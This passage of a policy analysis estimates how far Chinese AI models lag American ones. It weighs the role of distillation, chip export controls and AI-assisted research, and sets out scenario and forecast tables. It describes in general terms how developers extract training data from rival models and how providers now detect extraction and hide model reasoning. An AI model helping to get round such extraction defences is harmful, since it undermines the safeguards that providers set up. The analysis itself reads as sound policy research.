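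Researchers who build models disagree about why the gap is the size it is. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. By training on an American model's answers, a Chinese developer can acquire some of the resulting skill without repeating the trial and error. In one published experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

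In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks this overstates the benefit for frontier models. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says copied data mostly gives a model its starting point, while the large gains come from the developer's own reinforcement learning. Ho makes a similar point. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calls the impact of the campaigns described in Anthropic's February report "very mixed".

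The experiment and the objection are compatible, since a small model far behind its teacher can gain much more by imitating it than a 2.8-trillion-parameter model a few months behind. This is a reason to expect that distillation helps less at the frontier than DeepSeek's experiments suggest, and that IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is somewhat high.

#### What the accused and their critics answer

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation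 in The Straits Times. In September, Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the accusations to contain Chinese developers.

American companies train on other developers' models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, the parallel is weaker than if Thinking Machines had used fraudulent accounts.

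Some of the accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic's coding tools compete with cheaper Chinese ones. In a post about 2028, Anthropic calls for tighter export controls and credits Chinese progress to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. IFP recommends closing gaps in the chip controls and helping American companies counter distillation, so a large estimate also supports its case. Fudan University in Shanghai criticises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, to coordinate against Chinese rivals. The security agencies don't sell models, but they belong to a government that is defending its chip controls.

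Some of the most useful evidence on distillation comes from Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much his rivals copy. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as quoted by AI Under Heaven, he also thought that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" Claude.

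#### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, watch for bulk extraction and check the reasoning that users send back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected extraction. It says the measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99% and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

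These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Even a 90% cut may leave enough to be useful. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens and a 99% cut with 1 billion, so the two ends of Anthropic's range could have quite different effects. Hiding the reasoning protects coding less than mathematics, since customers still have to receive the code.

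Defences against distillation may affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that start-ups distil because they lack data, while the technology giants can use data from their other businesses. It notes in support that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign, so the defences could slow the big companies too.

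### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

The formula gives a rough size for each change. The figures below assume 13-fold growth in effective compute, except those for AI-assisted research, which use a seven-month lag and Epoch's pace of 14 points a year.

| Change | Assumption | Effect on the lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter chip rental rules | China loses a quarter of its compute | 1.3 months longer |
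| Tighter chip rental rules | China loses half of its compute | 3.2 months longer |
| More domestic chips | China's compute doubles relative to America's | 3.2 months shorter |
| Stronger defences | Distillation is worth two times the chips instead of four | 3.2 months longer |
| Stronger defences | Distillation stops completely | 6.5 months longer |
| AI-assisted research | American progress doubles in speed, Chinese does not | 2.5 months longer after a year |
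| AI-assisted research | Progress doubles in speed in both countries | 3.5 months shorter |

Even if every Chinese developer stopped work, the backward-looking lag would grow by only one month per month. A lag of 6.5 months in early December 2026 therefore can't reach 13 months before mid-June 2027, whatever happens to chips or distillation.

The Commerce Department has tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and on 16 November Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in Asia afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware, and Reuters linked Z.ai's release delays to the loss of access. Both reports suggest the rules are having an effect. The amount of compute China has lost isn't public, so the choice between one month and three is a guess. Chinese developers may also find capacity in other countries, as they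 did when direct sales ended.

Chinese chip production has to grow faster than American supply to shorten the lag. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire argued in 2025 that the chips Huawei plans to release up to 2028 improve little in quality, probably because its manufacturers can't make smaller transistors. Memory is also a limit, since Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures but still faces major bottlenecks. DeepSeek is trying to move its software to Huawei chips, which will help it use whatever supply there is.

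If the defences hold and IFP is right, the lag should move towards 13 months. If the benefit is instead around three months, at the low end of Ho's evidence, the lag would move to nine or ten months. The effect should first appear in models trained in 2027, because models released before the autumn had already used the data.

**AI-assisted research.** According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Thezvi notes that the acceleration is clear only after counting Anthropic's unreleased models. Ho says AI-assisted research could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same, because developers with more compute can run more AI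 researchers.

The lag in months would be slow to show this. If the American pace doubled today, Chinese models would spend the next seven months passing levels that American models had reached at the old speed, so the lag would stay at seven months while the gap on Epoch's index grew from 8 points to 16. After that, the lag would grow by half a month every month. The gap in points would therefore be an earlier sign of an American breakaway. If Chinese developers got the same speed-up through cheap copies of the same tools, the lag would halve within a few months and the gap in points would stay the same.

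### Forecasts, and what would show them wrong

Past estimates of the gap have erred in both directions. In spring 2025, shortly after R1, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted that China would match American models' capabilities that year, while stressing that America's larger stock of chips would give it an advantage. By December, China was 8.5 months behind on Epoch's index. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described a Chinese plan to stay within one to two years of America for the decade it would take to develop domestic chips. A lag of one to two years was too long, at least for 2026.

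Chinese lab leaders have been more cautious than the Western headlines about them. eWeek reported that speakers at a Tsinghua University summit in January 2026 gave cautious odds that China would overtake the US, and that one said even those might be "highly optimistic". Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said around the same time that the gap might be "actually widening". Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work. These leaders have a reason to sound pessimistic, since a chip shortage is an argument for more government support and looser American export controls.

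The table lists forecasts that could still prove right or wrong. The tests use the daily average of the gap on Epoch's index, which was about six months for the first eight months of 2026.

| Forecast | Claim | What would show it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, April 2026 | The gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years | A yearly average under three months before spring 2029 |
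| Tang Jie, early 2026 | The gap may be widening | A yearly average for 2027 below 2026's, in both months and points |
| AI Futures Project | China stays three to six months behind with a fifth of the compute | A yearly average of eight months or more |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Up to nine months if the defences hold | A lag still near six months at the end of 2027, with the defences in place |
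| Zhang Yiming, 2026 | Developers that distil can close the gap but will struggle to pass | A Chinese developer that relies on distillation takes first place |

The Tom's Hardware forecast will be tested first, because the defences and the rental rules arrived within weeks of each other. That timing also makes the result harder to interpret, since either could cause a longer lag in 2027. Comparing companies would help separate the two effects. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the rental rules should affect it less than they affect Z.ai, while the defences should affect both. ByteDance has chosen to give up distillation. If its models keep pace with Moonshot's and Z.ai's through 2027, distillation is probably worth much less than 6.5 months.
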